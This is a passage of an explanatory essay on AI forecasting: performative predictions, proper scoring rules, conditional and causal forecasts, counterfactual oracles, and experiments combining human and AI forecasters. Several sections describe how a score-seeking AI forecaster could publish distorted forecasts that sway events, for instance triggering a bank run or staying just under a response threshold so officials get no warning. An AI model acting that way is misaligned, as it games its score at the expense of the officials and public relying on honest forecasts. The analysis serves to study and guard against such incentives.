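Human experts also share errors, so replacing them with AI doesn't necessarily mean giving up independent judgment. Epidemiologists learn from the same textbooks, read the same journals and often know one another. Virologists overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Advisers may also stay close to the consensus because they find it safer to be wrong when everyone else is.

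The COVID-19 forecasting models that research teams built are a clear example of shared errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined their forecasts of case numbers for the CDC between July 2020 and December 2022. The models fell into a few families, and within a family the correlation between errors often exceeded 0.95. Combining forecasts from dozens of teams evidently added very little to the best single model. The combined forecast's average error was 34% smaller than a simple baseline's, and the best model's was 33% smaller. By the paper's calculation, the reduction would have been 97% if the errors had been independent and unbiased. No real group of forecasters could have achieved that, because a sudden new variant would have surprised all of them. Comparing every forecast with the same outcome also inflates the correlations.

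Some human herding is easier to prevent than the errors AI forecasters share. Spiro cites experiments in which people's estimates became less varied, and their average sometimes less accurate, once they could see one another's answers. The agency can avoid this by collecting its epidemiologists' forecasts privately before they meet or see the AI's 2% forecast. Keeping two AI forecasters from seeing each other's answers helps less, because much of what they have in common comes from their training. A change of base model can also introduce the same new error on the same day at every agency that uses the model, whereas a mistaken idea among epidemiologists usually spreads more slowly, and some of them may object to it as it does.

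The agency therefore has a reason to keep some of its human forecasters even if the AI is slightly more accurate. Suppose the epidemiologists' errors are 30% larger than the AI's, and the correlation between the two is 0.3. A plain average of their forecasts would then have an error variance 13% lower than the AI's alone. Averaging the AI's forecasts with those of a second AI, equally accurate but with an error correlation of 0.8, would lower the variance by only 10%. These correlations are invented, and the agency can't choose between the two options with any confidence until somebody measures the real correlations on the same questions.

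## Forecasts that change what they predict

Averaging forecasts and scoring them both assume that forecasts don't affect the event being predicted. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work on scoring rules has relied on it, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). The assumption fails when people act on a forecast. For example, if a warning leads a government to stop an outbreak, the warning will look wrong afterwards.

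A forecast is performative if publishing or using it changes the probability of the event. The health agency's bird flu forecast is only mildly performative. Buying vaccine won't stop a virus in poultry from mutating, so the chance of sustained human spread stays about the same unless a high forecast also leads to more testing and culling on farms. A forecast of how many people will die is much more performative, because the vaccine is meant to reduce deaths.

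### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Let f(p) be the probability of the event once a forecast of p is public. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f.

Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm unless they read a worrying forecast. The chance of a run is 5% if the published forecast is below 30%, and 90% otherwise. Now suppose an outbreak has a 60% chance of spreading if the forecast is below 40%, because nobody responds, and a 10% chance otherwise, because the government does. The table gives the resulting probabilities and the expected Brier scores (lower is better):

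| Published forecast | Chance of a bank run | Brier score | Chance of an outbreak | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.49 |
| 39% | 90% | 0.35 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.34 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.18 | 10% | 0.34 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.73 |

Forecasts of 5% and 90% for the bank would each prove accurate if published. A regulator who checked only the forecaster's calibration would find nothing wrong with either, even though publishing the 90% forecast starts the run.

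No published forecast of the outbreak is accurate. A forecast of 60% triggers a response that lowers the risk to 10%, and a forecast of 10% triggers no response, so the risk stays at 60%. A forecaster that minimizes its expected Brier score publishes 40%, the lowest number that triggers the response, even though the risk is then 10%.

No forecast of the outbreak can be accurate because the response starts abruptly at 40%. If f has no jumps, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. For example, if the government's response grows steadily with the forecast, so that f(p) = 60% − 0.5p, a forecast of 40% comes true.

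In both examples, the forecaster's best score coincides with the better outcome, but small changes reverse this. If the chance of a run were 15% in calm conditions and 95% in a panic, the two accurate forecasts would score 0.128 and 0.048. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would do best by starting the panic, because a near-certain run is easier to predict.

The outbreak example reverses if the government responds only to forecasts of 60% or more, and the risk is 90% without a response and 10% with one. A forecast of 60% then has an expected score of 0.34, while one just below 60% has a better score of about 0.18. The forecaster gets the best expected score by staying just under the threshold, which leaves the risk at 90%. For a forecast at or just below a threshold t, the expected score is t² + q(1 − 2t), or close to it, where q is the resulting risk. The forecaster therefore gains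 from a lower risk if the threshold is below 50% and from a higher risk if it is above 50%. Officials who set a high threshold to avoid false alarms could give the forecaster a reason not to warn them.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Economists have worried for almost a century that forecasts can change what they predict. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 work on economic forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought it into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default.

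Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, and optimal if it has the best expected score once its own influence counts. They show with a biased coin that these can differ. Suppose the chance of heads is

f(p) = 70% + 0.2 × (p − 50%).

A developer who ignores the forecast's effect on the coin might publish 70%, see heads 74% of the time, retrain the model to forecast 74%, and see heads 74.8% of the time. The forecast would eventually settle at 75%, where it is stable and accurate. But a forecast of 83.3% has a slightly better expected Brier score, 0.183 compared with 0.188, even though heads then comes up only 76.7% of the time. The exaggerated forecast is a little less accurate, but it scores better because it makes the coin more predictable.

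Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down like this when the forecasts' influence is weak enough and the scoring rule meets certain conditions. But in the outbreak example, a model retrained on each season's results would alternate between 10% and 60% indefinitely.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied forecasters that seek the best score under a proper scoring rule. Such a rule guarantees that accurate reports score best when forecasts don't affect outcomes. When they do, any strictly proper rule can give an inaccurate forecast the best score, even if only one forecast would be accurate and the forecast's influence is weak. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

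This is a problem for forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose a 10% forecast of a financial crisis would be accurate, and each percentage point change in the forecast moves the risk by 0.2 points in the same direction. Publishing 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.090. Publishing 0% lowers the risk to 8% and has a better expected score of 0.080. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 0%, even though the risk is about one in twelve. The logarithmic score penalizes a 0% forecast more heavily, and the best forecast under it is about 6%, when the risk is 9%.

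For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the error arbitrarily small, provided the forecast's influence is limited. These rules are impractical because they penalize errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for one near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the forecast with the best Brier score was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual ones. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

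Nobody has shown a deployed AI forecaster exploiting any of this. The evidence consists of proofs and toy simulations. The usual training on resolved questions gives a system little opportunity to learn to influence outcomes, because they are already fixed and influencing them can't improve its score. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeatedly choosing the best forecast for fixed outcomes leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions.

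The danger would increase if a developer trained on questions where clients had acted on the forecasts, or kept whichever version had the best live record. Either practice would favour versions whose influence helped their scores, even if nobody intended it. An agency that responds at a set threshold could check for an unusual number of forecasts just above or below it. This check would work better if the threshold weren't a round number (37%, for example), because all kinds of forecasters tend to use round numbers anyway.

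### When AI forecasts AI

Forecasts about AI are especially prone to affecting the outcomes they predict because AI developers and investors read them. AI systems also take part in many of the predicted events.

In July 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by verifying what data centres do. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope. If the movement's donors had read the forecasts and withdrawn their support, the treaty would have become even less likely.

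A forecast that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals might prevent attacks by prompting hospitals to fix their software, much as Perdomo and colleagues suggest that forecasts of crime locations may deter crime by directing police there. But it might also help attackers find poorly defended hospitals. Forecasts of AI adoption are more likely to be self-fulfilling, since a hospital may buy a system because it expects its competitors to, and the seller gains from a high forecast. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. An AI forecaster built on a model from OpenAI or Google doesn't meet that standard on questions about that company, even if its answers are unbiased.

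AI forecasters also trade. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and that rivals with similar systems were now competing for the same profits. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own figures. An AI trader moves the price toward its forecast, and other AI forecasters then use that price as evidence. Trading on an earthquake forecast affects only other forecasts, but trading on a forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because a falling share price can frighten depositors.

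In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a prediction market, the price ends up close to an accurate forecast if each trader is small. But a thousand traders who all follow one AI forecaster may move the market like a single large trader, so the result may not apply to them.

AI forecasters have a poor record on AI progress, which feedback may seem to explain. Their clearest miss was a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one. The result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, whose solutions can "blow up" in some cases, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize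 problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of the prize problems by December.

A belief about what AI could do helped produce this result. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that it heard rumours on September 1 that two of the problems had been solved. Those rumours, together with a jump in the performance of an unreleased model, led it to try all the open problems. Nothing in that account suggests that the 5% forecast mattered.

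The rumour may also have affected the timing more than the outcome. Two mathematicians, one at New York University and one at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI systems and made a breakthrough on August 15, before OpenAI began. They rushed to publish their own results when OpenAI's appeared.

Underestimation better explains the 5%. The forecasters couldn't test OpenAI's unreleased model, and an AI forecaster's base model is older than the systems whose progress it has to predict. Earlier forecasts were worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

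Feedback would also probably have made the low forecasts more accurate, because low forecasts should discourage investment and so slow progress. Feedback could explain the misses only if low forecasts spurred developers on. Researchers could test this by keeping some forecasts of AI progress secret and publishing others. If the secret forecasts turn out to be just as low, publication isn't the cause.

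### Conditional forecasts and causal ones

A conditional forecast can be accurate even when no single published number would be. For the outbreak, the forecaster could publish a probability of 60% if the government does nothing and 10% if it responds. Neither figure depends on how readers react to the forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, partly because officials have made little use of forecasts that don't show how their decisions would affect the outcome.

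Scoring is still a problem because only one of the two forecasts can be scored. Suppose the forecaster raises its forecast for what happens if the government does nothing from 60% to 95%. The government responds, so the exaggerated forecast is never tested. In this example, the forecaster's expected Brier score is also better (lower) if the government responds (0.09) than if it doesn't (0.24), so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate. One solution in the research that Oesterheld and colleagues review is for decision-makers to sometimes choose at random. A health agency could do this when deciding which of two similar districts gets extra testing first, but it could hardly do so when deciding whether to vaccinate a country.

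Mistaking a conditional forecast for a causal one, which isolates the effect of the decision, can make a useful vaccine look harmful. Suppose warning signs appear in 20% of years. The agency orders vaccine in 90% of those years and in 10% of quiet ones. In both kinds of year, the vaccine reduces the risk of a severe epidemic by 40%:

| | Share of years | Risk without the order | Risk with the order |
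|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Quiet | 80% | 5% | 3% |
| Conditional forecast, all years | | 6% | 22% |
| Causal forecast, all years | | 14% | 8% |

Each conditional forecast uses only the years in which the agency actually makes that choice. Most orders fall in dangerous years, so the risk given an order is (0.18 × 30% + 0.08 × 3%) / 0.26, or about 22%. Without an order it is about 6%. Someone who read these figures as effects would conclude that ordering vaccine more than triples the risk. The warning signs are a confounder, meaning something that affects both the decision and the outcome. The causal forecasts apply each choice to every year, so they show the real benefit.

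The remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the confounder too. The comparison between 50% and 30% is correct within the years with warning signs. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. At least one company, FutureSearch, tries something similar. It added explicitly causal forecasts after seeing a draft of Alexander's July article, though no study has shown how well they work.

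This approach fails if officials know something that the forecaster doesn't. If the agency orders vaccine because of a confidential laboratory report, the order is evidence of danger, and conditioning on public information doesn't remove the problem. The agency would have to share the report or ask the forecaster to assume that a coin toss decides whether it orders the vaccine. A coin toss carries no information about the virus, so a forecaster who applies the assumption gives a causal forecast.

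It is uncertain whether AI forecasters can answer such questions well. In an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, models did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and according to Alexander, they seemed to have partly misunderstood the concept. The Institute's November 2026 simulation study examined this ability in more detail. Using the strategy game Freeciv, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models for a probability, told them one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. The researchers calculated the right answer from the replays in which that fact was true.

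When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones, and only seven of the 24 models improved overall. The average squared gap from the true probability was 0.119, or a typical error of about 34 percentage points. No model beat a simple base rate from other games, which ignored the fact and had a typical error of about 25 points.

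These results are weaker evidence about conditional reasoning than they first appear. The models were bad at forecasting Freeciv before they were given the fact, and it made their forecasts only slightly worse. The forecasts worsened most on the 56 of 400 questions where the fact was about an earlier value of the same quantity. On the other 344, they improved slightly.

The models did better on an explicitly causal task. In four simulated epidemics, Lee and colleagues told them that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a highly effective vaccine on day 21, and asked how many people would then be infected. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But that baseline is a low standard, and the researchers had told the models exactly how well the vaccine worked, which a real agency would also have to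 estimate.

Neither simulation tests performative forecasts, because nobody inside the simulated world reads them. Lee and colleagues also warned in the Institute's earlier Freeciv study that skill against the game's rule-based opponents may not carry over to human-like adversaries who adapt. Researchers could test performative forecasts by having a simulated government respond to the published forecast. Replaying the same world with forecasts of 10%, 20% and so on would measure f(p) directly and show whether a forecaster trained in that world learned to exploit it.

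### Forecasts that nobody acts on

Keeping a forecast secret prevents only some of the reactions that could change the outcome. If only the central bank sees a forecast of a bank run, depositors can't panic over it, but the central bank may still lend the bank money because of it. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the forecast, and a leak could cause more alarm than routine publication.

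Stuart Armstrong proposed a more thorough design, the counterfactual oracle, which is described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A random process occasionally erases the AI's answer before anyone reads it, and the AI gets a score only in those cases. Since an erased answer can't influence anything, the AI's best strategy is to forecast what would happen if nobody read the answer. For the outbreak that is 60%, which is what officials need to know. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts because what happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the AI's score.

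If the agency gets one forecast a week and erases one in twenty, it can score only two or three a year. When it erases a genuine warning, the risk in the outbreak example stays at 60% instead of falling to 10%. Few ministers would accept losing a pandemic warning this way, though they might accept losing a routine forecast of hospital demand.

The agency also can't turn to a second AI forecaster whenever it erases the first one's answer. Armstrong's AI could anticipate this and forecast what would happen after the agency acted on the second answer. The same problem arises if the agency's epidemiologists would have raised the alarm anyway. The erased forecast then estimates the risk given their warning, and that risk may be only 10%.

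*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which warnings are erased only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so officials read every real warning. But the forecast then depends on how accurately the AI models a world without the warning, and there are no erased forecasts to check it against.

Ordinary tournaments already test forecasts that have little influence on events, since hardly anyone acts on a bot's entry in a Metaculus tournament. The agency could run a similar test by keeping a set of low-stakes questions and sealing the forecaster's answers until the outcomes are known. Good performance on these questions wouldn't prove that the forecaster behaves the same way when officials act on its forecasts, but it would give the agency a record for comparison.

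The agency should also separate the forecaster from anyone who can profit from the event. Astral Codex Ten mentions prediction-market traders who threatened journalists to suppress information that would have made them lose their bets, so a vendor should disclose its trading positions. A system that only returns a number can influence events only through its readers, but one that also trades, sends emails or runs part of the response has many more ways to make its forecasts come true. The agency therefore shouldn't let the same AI system both forecast an outbreak and manage the response.

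### Judging a warning that prevented the harm

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then appears to have been wrong. An agency that scored this forecast in the usual way would penalize the forecaster for helping. But if the agency assumed that every warning that didn't come true had prevented harm, it would never find out that its forecaster was giving needless warnings.

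When a forecast prompts a response and the predicted harm does not occur, that outcome provides very little evidence for or against the forecast. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of an outbreak at 60% without a response and 10% with one, while a sceptic put it at 5% in both cases. The government responded, and no outbreak followed. The forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 95%, so it only slightly favours the sceptic. Twenty such cases in a row would favour the sceptic by only about three to one.

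The agency therefore needs evidence about what would have happened without the response. One source is otherwise similar places that received the same warning and did nothing. But places often do nothing because they have good reason to feel safe, which confounds the comparison in the same way as the vaccine orders.

A fixed threshold provides a fairer comparison. If the government responds once the forecast reaches 40%, cases with forecasts of 38% or 39% should be much like those with forecasts of 40% or 41%, except for the response. Suppose there are 20 cases on each side of the threshold. If 12 of the cases just below it become outbreaks and only 2 of those just above it do, the warnings were justified and the response worked. If 2 cases on each side become outbreaks, the danger was exaggerated. This comparison fails if the forecaster nudges forecasts across the threshold, or if officials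 often respond below it. It also needs dozens of cases, so it suits local outbreaks much better than pandemics.

For a single large warning, the agency can score forecasts of the events that come before the response. A forecast of a bird flu pandemic should come with forecasts of how many farms will be infected next month and whether the virus will acquire a particular mutation. If no farms are infected and the mutation never appears, a vaccine that hadn't yet been distributed can't be the reason. The agency should ask for these forecasts when it receives the warning, along with the probabilities of the predicted outcome with and without a response, because a vendor who supplies them afterwards can choose figures that fit what happened.

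## What happens when people and AI forecast together

The health agency could use both its epidemiologists' forecast of 15% and the AI forecaster's 2%. It could combine them with a formula, or show the AI's forecast to an epidemiologist who then decides the final figure. A formula gives the AI's forecast the same weight every time, but a person may give it too much or too little, and experiments have found both errors.

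### When a less accurate forecaster still deserves weight

Suppose the epidemiologists' errors, measured from the true probability, are typically k times as large as the AI's, and the two sets of errors have correlation r. If neither side is biased, the combined forecast is most accurate when the epidemiologists get a weight of

(1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk)

and the AI gets the rest. With errors 30% larger than the AI's, k is 1.3:

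| Error correlation | Best weight on the epidemiologists | Error variance with that weight, compared with the AI alone | Error variance with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% lower | 33% lower |
| 0.3 | 32% | 19% lower | 13% lower |
| 0.6 | 19% | 4% lower | 6% higher |
| 0.77 | 0% | the same | 17% higher |

The weight on the epidemiologists' forecast falls to zero when r reaches 1/k, because their forecast then amounts to the AI's forecast plus noise and adds no information.

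If the correlation is 0.3, the agency should give the 15% forecast 32% of the weight and the 2% forecast 68%, which gives an average of about 6%. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives about 4%. The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds hardly matters for forecasts near 50%, but here it could affect whether the agency orders the vaccine.

The agency doesn't know how the AI's errors correlate with the person's, and may not know how accurate the AI is on this kind of question. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines when a decision-maker in that position can be certain of gaining from the AI. If the AI's forecasts track the truth at least a little and the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the AI some small weight is sure to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the gain is guaranteed only when the AI is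 accurate enough, or the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the overlap in their errors.

For predictions about 43 social science survey experiments, the paper found a correlation of 0.22 between human and AI errors. Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation to −0.34, and combining its forecasts with the human ones then gave a squared error about 6% lower than the human forecasts alone. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions, but the human forecasts in that data have a squared error of 0.51, about twice the error from answering 50% every time. Superforecasters scored about 0.11 on that benchmark, so the 0.96 probably reflects a problem with the data.

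### Mixing AI forecasts with market prices

The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices from busy prediction markets, but the best mixture of the two still put about a third of the weight on the AI. Alur and colleagues give a wide 95% confidence interval for that share, from 12% to 47%. On the easier ForecastBench questions, where the AI had already seen the market price, mixing the price in again made the Brier score slightly worse (0.079 instead of 0.075).

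A newer test was less favourable to AI. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved web search results for 150 questions on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, while the questions were still open. Four language models later forecast from the saved results without seeing the market price. On the 144 questions that had settled, the last forecasts before each event scored as follows:

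| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of the four models | 0.219 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One-fifth models, four-fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market price alone | 0.176 |

These scores imply that the best weight on the models was zero or slightly negative. The models used search results from one company and made one forecast each, so a full AI forecaster might have deserved more weight. Markets may also have become harder to improve on as AI systems have begun trading in them.

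The models responded to news faster than the market on at least one question, which asked whether a new release would earn an average review score above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after the release, and all four models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50%. An AI forecaster may therefore improve a crowd forecast most in the hours after news breaks.

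Adding a human expert's forecast to an AI's can also reduce accuracy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), people and language models judged the prospects of new ventures. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, but combining them with the best human's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67. Under the formula, a drop like this would be expected if the human got more weight than their accuracy justified.

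Letting the AI combine human forecasts with its own hasn't reliably worked either. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) reports no measurable improvement from adding the human crowd's current forecast to the prompt.

### Experiments with AI assistants

In the other arrangement, a person sees the AI's forecast and then decides. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early preregistered experiment on this, with the planned analysis published in advance. In November 2023, the 991 participants, recruited online, forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar's value in roubles.

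The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three chatbots. One was GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another was the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. None of the chatbots had internet access.

People who forecast with the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's. Those with the overconfident assistant made errors 28% smaller, even though its own forecasts were worse than the careful assistant's on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, while the careful assistant overestimated it by 20%.

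Much of the surprise came from a question about the bitcoin network's computing power. Some participants apparently confused this with the price of a bitcoin and answered far too low, so an assistant that suggested huge numbers helped them. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing the questions made people think harder. The assistants may also have helped because most people don't know figures such as how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a bad estimate keeps them from guessing wildly. Epidemiologists forecasting bird flu wouldn't benefit in that way.

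The experiment had no group without a chatbot, and it didn't test whether assisted people beat the assistant's own forecasts. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, made that comparison in a pilot study with 30 live Polymarket questions. Participants worked in teams of three, but each made their own forecasts. Afterwards, Ming sorted those who had used AI by how they had used it:

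| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who went back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 0.136 on average, hardly better than the people without it and far worse than the models alone. Even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answer apparently made it worse, since the weakest of the four models scored 0.071 by itself.

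The nine people who went back and forth with the AI did better than any single model. They explored what might make the forecast wrong and relied on the model for data. But they also scored much higher than the others on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well however they used the AI. Because the groups had only nine people each and Ming defined them after the event, the result justifies running a larger trial but not retraining the agency's staff.

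The value of advice depends on both how good it is and how far people move toward it. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people put a weight of 0.65 on advice from a company's AI and 0.55 on advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. In the epidemiologists' example with a correlation of 0.3, the ideal weight on the AI was 0.68, so an average person might come close. But the ideal weight changes with the adviser's accuracy, and people who can't observe that accuracy have little basis for adjusting.

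### Why the combination often does worse than the better partner

These experiments fit a pattern that extends well beyond forecasting. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

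Most of the tasks were decisions, in which people chose from fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was fake or which bird was in a photograph. On these tasks, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination did better by 0.19, though that gain could be due to chance. Ordering vaccine is also a decision, but it is very different from identifying a bird in a photograph, and most of the AI systems weren't language models.

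The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 when the AI was better, while adding the AI improved it by 0.46 when the person was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both when classifying hotel reviews and when classifying birds. People alone got 55% of the reviews right, and with the AI they got 69%, less than the AI alone. On birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. A person made the final choice in nearly all the experiments, and people who are poor at a task are probably also poor at noticing when the AI is wrong.

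Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. But in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone, so newer AI has evidently not solved the problem.

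Combining forecasts can make sense even if the result is worse than the better partner's own forecast, because an agency may not know beforehand which partner is better. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task. That fits with having the epidemiologists name warning signs for the AI to forecast, but the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

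### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. Schoenegger and colleagues' overconfident assistant had a similar effect on the crowd. Excluding the bitcoin question, the error of the group's median forecast averaged 0.28 with the overconfident assistant, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the careful assistant. The overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate on average, but it pulled many of them in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. These figures come from an unplanned analysis. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment which also found that AI advice can make individuals more accurate but the crowd less so.

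Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even though it is more accurate. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. The AI classified 76% of the images correctly, and the participants 62% on their own. Participants kept their original answer in 79% of rounds, and their accuracy rose only to 66%. On average, they believed the AI was right 68% of the time and were 74% confident in their own answers, so overconfidence could explain much of the result. The summary figures don't show whether they would have listened more to a human adviser.

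Whether dismissing the AI's warnings or relying on it too much is more dangerous for rare threats depends on how many threats it catches. Suppose that ten of 1,000 outbreaks are real threats. The AI warns about eight of them and also about 50 harmless outbreaks, so only about one warning in seven is real. After so many false alarms, officials might dismiss half of the real warnings and miss four threats. If epidemiologists working alone would have caught one of the two threats the AI missed, but stopped looking because it gave no warning, automation bias causes them to miss one threat.

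If the AI catches only three of the ten threats, then at the same rates people miss 1.5 threats through aversion to the AI and 3.5 through automation bias. The two losses are equal when the AI catches half the threats. No agency has seen enough pandemics to know what share of them its AI forecaster catches.

For this agency, automation bias is the more immediate danger. Its AI forecast is 2%, so the epidemiologists have no alarm to dismiss, but they may treat the low number as an all-clear. Automation bias is also harder to detect, because there is no dismissed warning on record for somebody to challenge.

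Practice could teach people when to trust the AI, but rare events give them few chances to practise. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. People and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone when people received both the AI's explanations and feedback on the outcomes, and tended to do worse when people received only explanations. Other differences between the studies might explain this result. An official who gets a persuasive explanation with every pandemic forecast but almost never learns the outcome is in the second, less favourable situation.

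### Whether experts keep the skill to check the AI

If the epidemiologists stop making their own forecasts, they may lose the ability to tell when the AI's forecasts are wrong. They could still catch factual mistakes in its rationales, but judging whether a forecast of 2% is too low for the evidence is a different skill that probably needs regular practice.

The available experiments give only indirect evidence about how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 estimates don't show these effects. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) did test people after taking the AI away. In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw the predictions of an AI that was right 94% of the time, and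 finally worked without help.

Three groups saw the same AI's predictions in different forms. The first saw its original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system. The second saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and often close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted category. In the final test, calibration improved only in the group that had seen the cautious probabilities, where a standard measure of calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate at classifying the cells.

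The most useful forecasts for making decisions may therefore be wrong for training staff. The agency's AI forecaster may push its forecasts toward 0% or 100% before reporting them, which could make them more accurate but also teach staff to be too certain. Showing staff the unadjusted forecasts during training might help. But the experiment measured what beginners learned in one short study, not how much skill experts might lose over years.

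Ming also tried an assistant that asked questions and withheld answers. 30% of people went back and forth with it, compared with 21% for the ordinary models, but users rated it only about 1 or 2 out of 10. Staff under pressure would probably stop using it. The agency could more easily have its epidemiologists forecast one in five of its short-term questions without AI. If their scores worsened from year to year while the questions stayed about as hard, the agency would have evidence that their forecasting skill was fading.

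### How long people will add accuracy

Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* for combining superforecasters with AI rather than using either alone. Its main argument is that AI is strong where data is plentiful, as in weather, sports and finance, and weaker where data is sparse and context matters. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment told the *New York Times* that machines are "backward looking by definition" when the environment is changing.

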